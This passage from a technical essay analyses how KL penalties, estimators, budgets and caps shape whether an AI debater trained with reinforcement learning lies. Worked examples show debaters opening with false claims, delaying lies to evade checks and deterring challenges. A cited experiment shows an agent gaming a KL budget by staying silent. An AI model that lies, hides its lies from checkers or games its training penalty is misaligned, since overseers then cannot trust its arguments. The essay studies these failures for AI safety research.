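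The general proof has two steps. First, the full game's equilibrium must also be an equilibrium of the subgame. The objective for the whole game splits into what happens before the subgame, what happens in other branches, and the probability of reaching the subgame times its value. The penalty gives every move some probability, so play sometimes reaches the subgame, and any change that helped a player there would also improve the whole objective. At equilibrium no such change exists. Second, Perolat and colleagues had already shown that the subgame has only one equilibrium for any α above zero and any reference that gives every move some probability. Solving the subgame separately must therefore give the same play there as solving the full game, provided that the separate solution starts from the correct beliefs about hidden information.

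The whole-strategy penalty is not subgame-consistent. It fails at the first step because the opponent's contribution to the reach probability multiplies the payoffs but not the KL term.

Sokota and colleagues checked the result on the modified rock-paper-scissors game and on Kuhn poker. Without a penalty, the separately solved strategies remained easy to exploit in the original game. With a fixed penalty, their exploitability settled at a low but positive level, and with a gradually decreasing penalty, it approached zero.

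They also give a limit on how much a penalized equilibrium can lose to a perfect opponent. If the reference gives every move a probability of at least ε, the exploitability is at most

α·T·|log ε|.

T is the horizon, the total number of moves in the game by both players. The formula comes from adding up the largest possible KL penalty at every move. Actual losses can be much smaller. In the rock-paper-scissors example, T is 2 and ε is one third, so the limit is 0.22, while the true exploitability is 0.017.

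The limit soon becomes uninformative as games get longer. In a debate of 20 moves, with α = 0.1 and a reference that gives every move at least a 1% chance, the limit is 9.2, although exploitability cannot exceed 1 if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. To guarantee the same exploitability in a debate ten times as long, α would have to be ten times smaller. That would also weaken the pull towards an honest reference at every move, and if the judge sometimes rewards lies, a debater may become hard to exploit by learning to lie.

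## Token penalties in language-model training

A language model writes each statement in a debate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a single turn can contain hundreds of decisions. At each decision, the information set is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the move is the next token. Training programs usually compute the KL penalty token by token, and how they apply it determines whether it is a whole-play or a per-decision penalty.

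### The chain rule for text

Let x be the prompt, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the text, and hₙ the prompt plus all tokens before yₙ. For the trained model π and the reference ρ, write

ℓₙ = log(π(yₙ|hₙ)/ρ(yₙ|hₙ))

for the log-ratio of one token. As with the plays of a game in the first section, these terms add up to the log-ratio of the whole text, ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T. Averaging over texts that the trained model writes gives

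KL(whole text) = E[Σₙ KL(π(·|hₙ)‖ρ(·|hₙ))].

In language-model training, the whole-sequence KL penalty is the sum of the per-token penalties, with each token counted as one decision. The trained model, not the reference model, generates the prefixes on which these penalties are computed. If the KL divergence from the reference averages 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens, the whole-sequence divergence is 10 nats.

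### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

As with NashPG, two programs can compute the same KL and still train the model differently if only one of them accounts for how early choices affect which later ones come up.

One option is to subtract β·(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) from the reward for the text. The program then treats the penalty like any other part of the score. The other option is to add the token KLs to the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates to update the model. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the gradient of the penalty in each case, using exact token KLs for the loss:

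- KL in the reward: E[Σₙ (ℓₙ + ℓₙ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)·∇log π(yₙ|hₙ)]
- KL in the loss: E[Σₙ ℓₙ·∇log π(yₙ|hₙ)]

The factor ∇log π(yₙ|hₙ) is the change in the parameters that makes token n more likely. The term in front of it sets how strongly the penalty opposes that change. Putting KL in the reward penalizes each token for its own divergence and all the divergence after it, whereas putting KL in the loss penalizes each token only for its own divergence.

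When the KL penalty is in the reward, its gradient comes from treating the whole text as a single move. This gradient is the average of (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T)·∇log π(y|x), and ∇log π(y|x) is also a sum over tokens, so the product has one term for every pair of tokens. Terms that pair token n with an earlier log-ratio average to zero, because the prefix hₙ fixes the earlier log-ratio and ∇log π(yₙ|hₙ) averages to zero over the possible next tokens. When the penalty is in the loss, its gradient comes from differentiating the KL at each prefix while holding the prefix fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this a partial gradient because it leaves out the effect of each token on later ones.

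### From the gradients to the two penalties

These two placements lead to two of the penalties from earlier sections. The argument below derives this from the gradients above; neither paper states it.

Suppose the policy is a table with separate probabilities for every prefix, and training settles where the average gradient is zero. Making token a more likely at prefix h raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance of reaching h times the action value Q(h,a). With KL in the loss, it raises the penalty in proportion to the same chance times β·log(π(a|h)/ρ(a|h)). The chance of reaching h cancels. Since no shift of probability between tokens can still help, the quantity

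Q(h,a) − β·log(π(a|h)/ρ(a|h))

must be the same for every token. Solving for π gives π(a|h) ∝ ρ(a|h)·exp(Q(h,a)/β), where Q contains no KL. This is the per-decision penalty, and with a uniform reference its solution is the agent QRE.

When the reward includes the KL penalty, the same steps apply, except that we subtract β times the expected KL of later tokens from Q(h,a). This is the whole-sequence penalty, and its solution matches the one from backward induction on the game.

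The argument still holds when an opponent speaks between the model's turns, because the opponent's part of the reach probability cancels too. So neither placement gives the whole-strategy penalty. That would require KL in the reward together with the importance-sampling correction described earlier.

Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same parameters for every prefix, and a rarely reached prefix has little influence on them. The derivation shows what each placement of the penalty pushes the policy towards, but an actual training run may end somewhere else.

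### A false claim four tokens long

Suppose a model receives a reward of 5 for writing a certain false claim and 0 for anything else, with β = 1. The claim is four tokens long. At each step, the reference model continues the claim with probability 0.1, so it writes the whole claim once in 10,000 texts on average.

| Probability of continuing the claim | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Whole claim |
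|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| KL in the reward | 11% | 22% | 64% | 94% | 1.5% |
| KL in the loss | 85% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 66% |

Putting the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss gives the same result at the last token, because no KL comes after it. At earlier tokens, KL in the reward makes continuing the claim less attractive, because every remaining token adds to the penalty. With KL in the loss, the later payoff counts in full at every step. The model trained this way has an average payoff of 3.3, but its texts are 5.8 nats from the reference, so it scores lower on the whole-text objective than a copy of the reference would.

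If the claim were a single token, both placements would give 1.5%. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of weak and strong lies, except that here the model's vocabulary determines how the choice is divided.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) finds a related gap when the reference is the sampler, an earlier copy of the model that wrote the training texts. The token-level target multiplies the sampler's probability for each token by exp(advantage/β) and normalises. The advantage is how much better the token does than the sampler's average at that prefix if the sampler writes the rest of the text. Multiplying these targets together gives the whole-text solution only if the normalising terms add up to the same total for every text.

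In the four-token example they don't. If the sampler is the reference, the token-level target gives the false claim a probability of 0.15%, because the sampler would probably abandon the claim before finishing it. The original Diplomacy agent underestimated its later moves in the same way. Zhang notes that using values that account for the best later choices, including their KL, restores the whole-text solution.

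### When the later tokens matter

The difference between the two placements is small when the model stays very close to its reference. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, study adding a vector to a model's internal state before each token, without changing the model's parameters. They divide the gradient of the whole-text KL into the same two parts, one for the current token and one for later tokens. For small vectors, the first part grows in proportion to the vectors' size, while the second grows at most with its square. Their approximation drops the second part and holds for texts of a fixed length.

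This happens because KL grows roughly with the square of the difference between two policies when that difference is small. In the small debate, the reference defends a challenged lie 1% of the time. If A does so 2% of the time, the expected later KL for each false opening is only 0.002 nats, compared with 1.05 nats if A does so 60% of the time.

The later part may not be negligible even when the average KL is low, because a large departure can occur at a rare prefix. Under the per-decision penalty, A's divergence averages 0.076 nats per debate, even though its decision about the defence is 2.1 nats from the reference.

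### Estimating the KL from one token

Computing the KL at a prefix exactly means adding up a term for every token in the vocabulary, which typically has 130,000 to 260,000 entries. Most programs use only the token that the model drew. With w = ρ(yₙ|hₙ)/π(yₙ|hₙ), the common estimators are:

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = (log w)²/2
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 and K3 average to the true KL. K3 is also never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. K2 has the wrong average in general.

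When a program puts an estimate in the loss and differentiates it, it treats the drawn token as fixed and leaves out the effect of the parameters on which token the model draws. K1's gradient then averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. K2 has the correct gradient for the token's KL, even though its average value is wrong. K3 has the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), which is the KL with the trained model and the reference swapped.

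The reason is that the gradient of K3 is (1 − w)·∇log π(yₙ|hₙ). The part without w averages to zero. In the other part, multiplying by w turns an average over the trained model's tokens into an average over the reference's tokens, which leaves the gradient of KL(ρ‖π). Tang and Munos point out that this penalty comes entirely from the term w − 1, which K3 includes only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the penalty but leave the KL estimate correct on average.

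Putting K3 in the loss became common with GRPO, a popular method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. Language-model papers usually call KL(π‖ρ) the "reverse" KL, so "swapped" below means KL(ρ‖π).

### What the swapped penalty permits

At a single decision, the swapped penalty has its own solution. The player maximises Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − β·KL(ρ‖π) with probabilities that add up to 1. At the best policy, Q(a) + β·ρ(a)/π(a) must equal the same number λ for every move, so

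π(a) = β·ρ(a)/(λ − Q(a)).

λ is the number above every Q(a) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Q is 0 for honesty and 4 for lying, β = 1, and the reference lies 1% of the time. Then 0.99/λ + 0.01/(λ − 4) = 1, which gives λ = 4.013 and a lying rate of 75%. The usual penalty gives a lying rate of 36%.

| Extra payoff from lying | Lying under the usual penalty | Lying under the swapped penalty |
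|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 51% |
| 4 | 36% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 90% |

The swapped penalty weights each move by how often the reference makes it. It therefore penalizes a model for making the reference's common moves less often, but the penalty for adopting a rare move hardly depends on how rare the move is. If the reference lied only once in a million times, a gain of 4 would still produce lying 75% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. The swapped penalty is safer only when the gain is very large, because the honest move's probability then falls in proportion to 1/gain instead of exponentially.

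In the small debate, using K3 in the loss would lead A to open with a false claim 51% of the time and defend it 80% of the time when challenged. With the usual KL direction, these rates would be 4.3% and 60%. Training may approach these solutions slowly if the model rarely tries lying.

### Stability and test scores

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in both places. An estimator's gradient is unbiased if it equals the true whole-text gradient on average.

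| Estimator | Place | Gradient for the whole-text KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Averages zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased, with the direction swapped | Stable |

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1 and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and noise explain the collapse with K3 in the reward. The formula also shows a more specific problem, because K3 is large when the model has made a token much rarer than under the reference. Subtracting K3 from the reward then punishes the model for choosing that token, which makes it rarer still.

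K1 in the reward gave better test results than K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science subjects. In a further test with Qwen, putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss also beat K3 in the loss alone. This placement makes the gradient unbiased too.

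These results favour the unbiased gradient, but they don't show whether the benefit comes from counting the KL of later tokens. K1 in the reward differs from K3 in the loss in two ways. It has the usual direction instead of the swapped one, and it includes later KL. Separating the two effects would require a run with the usual direction in the loss, for example with K2, which Shah and colleagues did not include.

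Scores also generally fell as β rose, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the texts come from older copies of the model. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilised otherwise unstable runs there, although all four placements are biased in that setting.

Tang and Munos compared the directions more directly. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave nearly the same reward at each level of KL. The model stayed so close to its reference that the direction mattered little.

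They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, where the KL was much larger at the start. Token-level K3 reduced the usual KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the whole-text gradient reduced it faster. This is the best evidence here on keeping a model near a reference, because the experiment measured the divergence itself instead of test scores.

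### The evidence for token-level KL

*EMA Policy Gradient* recommends the opposite for long reasoning and tool use, arguing that penalizing each token for all later divergence doesn't help when texts are long and rewards are reliable. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged accuracy over seven sets of questions.

| Method | KL | Reference | Average accuracy |
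|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 5.9% |
| WARP | Whole-text | Moving average | 10.6% |
| GRPO | Token-level, K3 | Fixed | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving reference | Token-level, K3 | Moving average | 34.8% |

The moving reference is an average of the model's recent parameters. The last two rows differ only in this reference, which adds 3.6 points. WARP and the last method both use a moving reference, so the 24.2-point gap between them can't come from that choice alone. But WARP is a separate method, and there is no run of the same program with only the placement of the KL changed. The token-level runs also used the swapped KL direction. So the gap is weak evidence that token-level KL by itself is better, especially since Shah and colleagues got good results with whole-text KL on shorter answers.

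A better estimate of the token KL made a larger difference than the moving reference. The paper's "top-k" estimator computes the exact terms for the 32 most likely tokens and samples one of the others. With the swapped direction, it raised accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. With the usual direction, it reached only 36.4%, or 42.5% with an added term that encourages randomness. An estimator like this could also help with rare lies, because it can penalise the probability a model gives to a lie even when the lie isn't sampled.

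The settings in these experiments would not keep a debater close to an honest reference. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference's odds by exp(1000) under the usual penalty, so a converged policy would follow the reward almost completely. The penalty was meant to prevent training from collapsing. The recommended reference also moves 1% of the way towards the model every 10 steps. If the model stopped changing, the reference would cover half the distance to it in about 690 steps.

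### Averaging over length

Training programs usually average the per-token terms instead of summing them, because texts differ in length. Shah and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and *EMA Policy Gradient* does the same in its search experiments. If the division applies equally to the reward and the KL, it changes only the size of the update, not the balance between them.

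In its mathematics experiments, *EMA Policy Gradient* averages the per-token reward and KL terms within each answer, so the two terms shrink together as the answer gets longer. A token in a 100-token answer therefore has ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. If an honest argument is longer than a false one, its reward and KL terms both have less influence on the tokens where the two arguments diverge.

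A worse problem would arise if a program subtracted the average KL per token from a reward that was not also divided by the number of tokens. A model that always lies, when its reference model lies one time in a hundred, has a KL of 4.6 nats. With β = 1, the penalty would be 0.09 for a 50-token answer and 0.009 for a 500-token one. The model could therefore reduce the penalty for lying by padding its answers with ordinary text.

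### The claim and its wording

Padding adds nothing to the total KL if it follows the reference. To see why, divide a text into the claim it makes and the words it uses to make it. Since the text determines the claim, its probability is the probability of the claim times the probability of the wording given the claim. Taking the log-ratio and averaging gives

KL(text) = KL(claims) + average KL(wording given the claim).

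The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* uses the same kind of sum for software agents, where differently formatted outputs can run the same database query.

Suppose the reference model outputs a certain false claim one time in a hundred, in a thousand equally likely phrasings. A model that always outputs the claim, but varies the phrasing as the reference does, has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference. If it always uses the same phrasing, the divergence is 11.5 nats, and the extra 6.9 comes from the wording.

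If the payoff depends only on the claim, the optimal policy words the claim as the reference policy would. This holds for whole-text and token-level penalties, and for both directions of KL. At a token where every continuation has the same value, the optimal policy under each penalty matches the reference exactly. A long, fluent lie therefore need not have a higher KL than a short one.

This assumes that the reference would continue the lie once started, but an honest reference might correct itself. If it had a 10% chance of doing so after each sentence, a model that never corrected itself would add about 0.1 nats per sentence, or 2.1 nats over 20 sentences.

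A judge may also reward confident or elaborate wording, which would make the model depart from the reference in style as well as substance. The total KL then doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from false claims. Measuring the divergence in style and substance separately would require sorting texts by the claims they make, which is much harder for arguments than for database queries.

A penalty computed on debates in one format may be a poor guide to how close the same debater stays to the reference in another. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* trained a small model to carry out tasks on web pages, then reversed the order of the fields in its input. The correct decisions stayed the same, but the model's most likely action changed at about half of the decision points, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

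### Where the divergence falls in a text

For a single answer under the whole-text penalty, theory predicts which tokens will change. Let V(h) be β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference's continuations from prefix h. The log-ratio of each token is then

ℓₙ = (V(hₙ₊₁) − V(hₙ))/β.

A token's probability changes only if choosing it alters the prospects for the rest of the text. In the four-token example, the first token barely improves those prospects, so its probability barely changes, while the probabilities of the third and fourth tokens change a great deal. With KL in the loss, all four probabilities change by almost the same amount.

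*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement, which comes from safety training. It compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. This fits the formula, because the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. This concentration also left a weakness, because the model often continued a harmful answer if a user supplied its first words.

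Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Vassoyan and co-authors to ignore the KL penalty at critical tokens so that the model explores more. In a debate, the critical tokens could be the ones that commit a debater to a false claim, where an honest reference model matters most.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* measured how divergence builds up over a run for agents that make many decisions. It compared a 9-billion-parameter model with a stronger one on coding tasks, using five sets of tools and instructions. It grouped actions into categories such as inspecting or modifying files, so differences in wording didn't count. The estimated divergence per decision was similar under two of the setups, Terminus-2 and DeepAgents. But the model made nearly three times as many calls under DeepAgents, and the estimated total was 0.43, compared with 0.13 under Terminus-2.

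## Where dishonest moves fall in a long debate

You can't tell from a debater's total KL divergence where in the debate the lies are. Ten slightly doubtful claims can add up to as many nats as one outright falsehood. Where the lies fall depends on the penalty rule, on how the payoffs reward lying, and on what the reference policy does once it has told a lie. The calculations below use invented payoffs to illustrate this and don't predict what any trained model will do.

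### Ten claims and one prize

Suppose a debater makes ten claims. Under the reference policy, each claim is a lie with probability 0.01, regardless of the earlier claims. Telling at least one lie adds 4 to the debater's reward, perhaps because one false premise is enough to support a false conclusion, and further lies add nothing. The penalty strength is α = 1. Nobody else moves, so the whole-play and whole-strategy penalties are the same.

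Under the whole-play penalty, the debate is in effect a single choice between staying honest throughout and lying at least once. Under the reference, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of debates contain a lie. Multiplying the odds of a dishonest debate by exp(4) raises this to 85%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. In this example, the evidence favours debates with a lie, regardless of where the lie occurs. About 96% of the dishonest debates therefore contain exactly one lie, which is about equally likely to be in any of the ten claims.

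Under the per-decision penalty, we have to calculate the chances of lying backwards from the tenth claim. If the debater reaches that claim without having lied, lying earns 4 more reward than honesty, so it lies 36% of the time. At the ninth claim, honesty already has an expected reward of 4 × 0.36 = 1.4, because the debater may still lie at the tenth. Lying immediately earns only 2.6 more than that, so the debater lies 12% of the time. Repeating this step back to the first claim gives the following chances of lying.

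| First lie occurs at | Whole-play | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Claim 5 | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Claim 9 | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Claim 10 | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| Any claim | 85% | 65% |

Under the per-decision rule, the debater tends to delay lying because it counts the payoff from a later lie but not the later KL. At the first claim, the chance to lie later is worth 2.5 under this rule and 1.7 under the whole-play rule, which subtracts the later KL. As a result of the delay, about half of the per-decision debater's total KL falls on the last claim. An opponent who could check only that claim would find the first lie in 30% of the dishonest debates, compared with 10% under the whole-play rule.

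The per-decision rule produces fewer lies than the whole-sequence rule here but produced more in the small debate, so neither rule is stricter in general. The per-decision rule ignores later KL, so it favors moves that lead to large departures from the reference later on. In the small debate it favored a false opening, and here it favors an honest claim that leaves the lie for later.

If each lie instead earns 0.4, ten lies together earn the same 4, but the reward for lying about one claim no longer depends on the other claims, so the two rules agree. The debater lies about each claim 1.5% of the time and tells at least one lie in 14% of debates. A penalty of this strength works well against many small, separate rewards for lying, but badly against one large reward that any of several lies can earn. Longer debates make the second problem worse because they contain more places to lie. Always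 lying about one particular claim requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, while always lying at least once among the ten claims requires only 2.3.

### A reference that stands by its lies

In the small debate, the reference almost always retracted a false opening when B challenged it. A language model trained to continue text may do the opposite, because defending the claim is a natural way to continue a document that has already made it. The next table shows how often the trained debater opens falsely when we change only how often the reference in the small debate defends its own false opening.

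| Reference defends a challenged lie | Per-decision | Whole-play | Whole-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

In the last row, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the rules differ in how they treat KL after the opening and there is now very little of it. Always defending adds 0.1 nats of KL if the reference defends 90% of the time, compared with 4.6 nats if it defends 1% of the time. Only the opening can still incur a large penalty. Under all three rules, A defends at least 99% of the lies that B challenges, and about 5% of debates contain a defended falsehood.

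Ordinary testing could easily miss the difference between these references. Each opens honestly 99% of the time, and they behave differently only after B challenges a false opening, which happens in one reference debate out of 200. To find out which kind of reference they have, researchers would need to write the false opening themselves and see what the model does next.

### Do language models take back their errors?

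Several experiments have done something like this, mostly with mistakes instead of deliberate lies. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, correct answers were 64.5% less frequent when the error was in the model's own text. So the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

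Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, measured how often models retract wrong answers that they had produced and could recognise as wrong when asked separately. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters spontaneously retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and question set. An internal signal that tracks whether the model currently treats its answer as true predicted retraction well. Pushing this signal towards "false" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones.

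Reasoning models do better in some tests. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and inserted errors into the earlier answers. Ordinary models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, while recent reasoning models were unaffected. But Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that three DeepSeek models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems even though a planted error remained in their reasoning. When the reasoning went wrong by itself, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time. Tests with planted errors may therefore make a reference look more self-correcting than it is.

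In the small debate, A has to answer a challenge, and models do change their answers when challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed answers to arithmetic questions with and without a line of pushback from the user. When the user mildly disputed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than correct ones, a difference of 65 percentage points. It usually recalculated first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion.

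A written argument can make a model less likely to correct an error. When Huang and Zhang planted a full derivation with one corrupted step, Sonnet 4.6 was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to abandon the wrong answer under dispute than when they planted the wrong value alone. It still corrected the flawed derivation in 57% and 38% of replies under the two kinds of dispute. The effect depended on the wording of the challenge and on the model. The result is still worrying for debate, where false claims usually come with arguments.

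Base models early in training may not hold any position consistently. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, planted moral verdicts in 741 model checkpoints. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark from the user, which is close to chance. Later models favor their own views more. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that eight chat models generally gave more weight to a position on a moral dilemma when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment.

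An earlier answer also affects answers about other claims, though not always in the same direction. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a yes or no answer to one question and measured its effect on a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. The planted answer left a clear trace inside all 22 models. In three instruction-tuned models, strengthening that trace pushed the second answer the opposite way for 14% to 49% of questions. A reference that has lied about one of ten claims could therefore become more or less likely to lie about the next, so the first example simplifies by treating the 1% chances as independent.

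These results make a 90% defence rate plausible for an ordinary text model that nobody challenges. After a challenge, the rate could be almost anything, so researchers would have to measure it for the particular reference. They can also change it through training. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections and reduced the gap between the two conditions by 76%. Similar training for a debate reference might limit false openings more than switching penalty rules would.

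### Prices, budgets and caps

A large enough payoff always outweighs a KL penalty and makes a lie worthwhile. A hard limit on KL, by contrast, stays the same however large the payoff. The limit can apply to the whole debate, as a budget, or to each token separately, as a cap.

If the reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a lie at one particular token of a 5,000-token debate, making that lie certain adds log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats to the KL divergence. Averaged over the debate, that is 0.0028 nats per token, so a chart of average per-token KL during training would show almost no change.

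- With a penalty of α = 1, the debater tells the lie half the time if it pays 13.8 more than honesty.
- With a budget of 13.8 nats for the whole debate, the debater can spend everything at that token and always lie.
- With a cap of 0.0028 nats at every token, it can raise the probability of the lie only to about 0.05%.

The cap is very effective here because the lie depends on a single token. If the debater could lie at any of the 5,000 tokens, each time with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, and one lie were enough, the same cap would allow a lie in about 93% of debates. The cap also restricts harmless changes. Where the reference gives two words equal probability, the debater can raise one of them from 50% to only about 54%.

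Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested KL budgets on a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and a copy of the open-weight model Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the reference model. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. By design, its total KL divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode.

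The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and short turns fit more replies into the episode. Silence is unlikely at the start of a conversation, so the agent used most of its KL budget on the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could also change the line spacing to fit in still more turns.

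With a self-consistent reference, the agent incurs a KL penalty only for switching to a new pattern, because the reference then continues that pattern. A lie early in a debate could work the same way if the reference tends to defend what it has already written.

Cohen and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget the same. As conversations got longer, KL per token fell, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. They advise practitioners to watch total KL instead of KL per token. The experiment used only a few training runs and one simple reward, but the arithmetic of the one-in-a-million lie supports the same advice.

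They had first tried a fixed penalty per token and couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty made no difference, or it never learned anything. The formula for a single decision may explain why. If the reference makes a move one time in a million, the trained agent makes it 2% of the time when the gain is 10α and 98% of the time when the gain is 18α. For a fixed gain, raising the penalty strength α by 80% is therefore enough to cut the rate from 98% to 2%.

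Their theory also raises a worry about references that imitate people. An ideal imitator would consider every computable hypothesis about the people in its data and give less weight to longer programs. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some new kind of event happens, and then do whatever maximises the reward. The data can't rule this out, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, this hypothesis gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the normal one. An agent can then follow it indefinitely for a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. More data doesn't solve the problem as long as simple new events keep occurring. In a debate, the new event might be a challenge that no honest debater in the data ever faced.

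A KL penalty can miss dishonest moves because the reference only approximates the people the designers trust. If honest debaters never tell a certain lie but the reference tells it one time in a thousand, a trained debater can copy the reference exactly and incur no KL penalty, even though its KL divergence from the honest debaters is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, it never overestimates how often the trusted people it imitates would take an action, so a KL budget measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from those people. Nobody can compute this imitator in practice, and it might ask for help often.

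In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. Another suggested measuring KL at several scales, for example on tokens and on summaries of the text. Like the KL of claims in the previous section, the KL of summaries is already part of the text's total, so measuring it wouldn't reveal new divergence. But it would let designers penalize changes in what a debater claims more heavily than changes in wording.

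Another post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, argues from intuition that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and barely restrains long-term plans. The teacher experiment partly supports this. An improbable plan incurs the same penalty in nats as any other equally improbable text, but many bad plans require only one improbable step.

### When the opponent decides whether to challenge

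So far, B has challenged a fixed share of false openings. Now B chooses whether to challenge, with payoffs opposite to A's and no KL penalty. If B lets a false opening pass, B loses 1. If B challenges and A defends with probability d, B loses 5d − 1 on average. B therefore does better by challenging only if A would defend less than 40% of the time.

| Penalty on A | Reference defends | B challenges | A defends if challenged | False openings |
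|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision or whole-play | 1% | Never | 60% | 2.7% |
| Whole-strategy | 1% | 84% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Any of the three | 90% | Never | 90% or more | 2.7% |

In the first row, A would defend too often for a challenge to be worthwhile, so B stays silent and every false opening succeeds. The 60% is what A would do if B challenged anyway. Under the whole-strategy penalty, A no longer deters every challenge. If B rarely challenged, A would move back towards the reference, which retracts, and B would gain by challenging more. At equilibrium, B is indifferent between challenging and staying silent, and false openings are slightly rarer than under the reference.

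The last row shows the limits of this benefit. When challenges are rare, the whole-strategy rule makes A copy the reference closely, including any flaws. If the reference defends its lies, B has no reason to challenge under any of the rules. The transcripts would then contain no challenges, and a reader couldn't tell whether the claims were true or B just had no reason to challenge false ones.

Budgets can be weak in rare branches too. If a budget applies to KL averaged over play, a departure in a branch reached in one debate out of 1,000 uses only a thousandth of its local KL. If the reference policy would defend a lie there with probability one in a million, always defending it would use only 0.014 nats. In their theory, Cohen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the budget to hold for every possible sequence of replies, however unlikely.

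B may also have to check a claim to tell whether it is false. The debate then resembles an inspection game, where one player may break a rule and the other decides whether to look. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the only equilibrium of the standard version, one player sometimes breaks the rule and the other sometimes inspects. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this to an AI that solves tasks and another that audits it. In that setting, larger penalties for the solver lead to fewer audits but don't change the equilibrium rate of honest work, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

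A stronger KL penalty on A can also reduce B's checking without reducing A's lying. Suppose B loses 1 point for each check and gains 20 for each lie it finds, while A gains 4 from an unchecked lie and loses 4 from a discovered one. B is indifferent to checking when A lies 5% of the time. If the reference policy lies 1% of the time and the penalty weight α is 1, B has to check 29% of claims to keep A at that rate. Doubling α reduces the checks to 9%, but A still lies 5% of the time. B stops checking and A's lying falls below 5% only when α exceeds about 2.4. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites laboratory experiments in which offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts, so trained debaters might not follow this pattern exactly.

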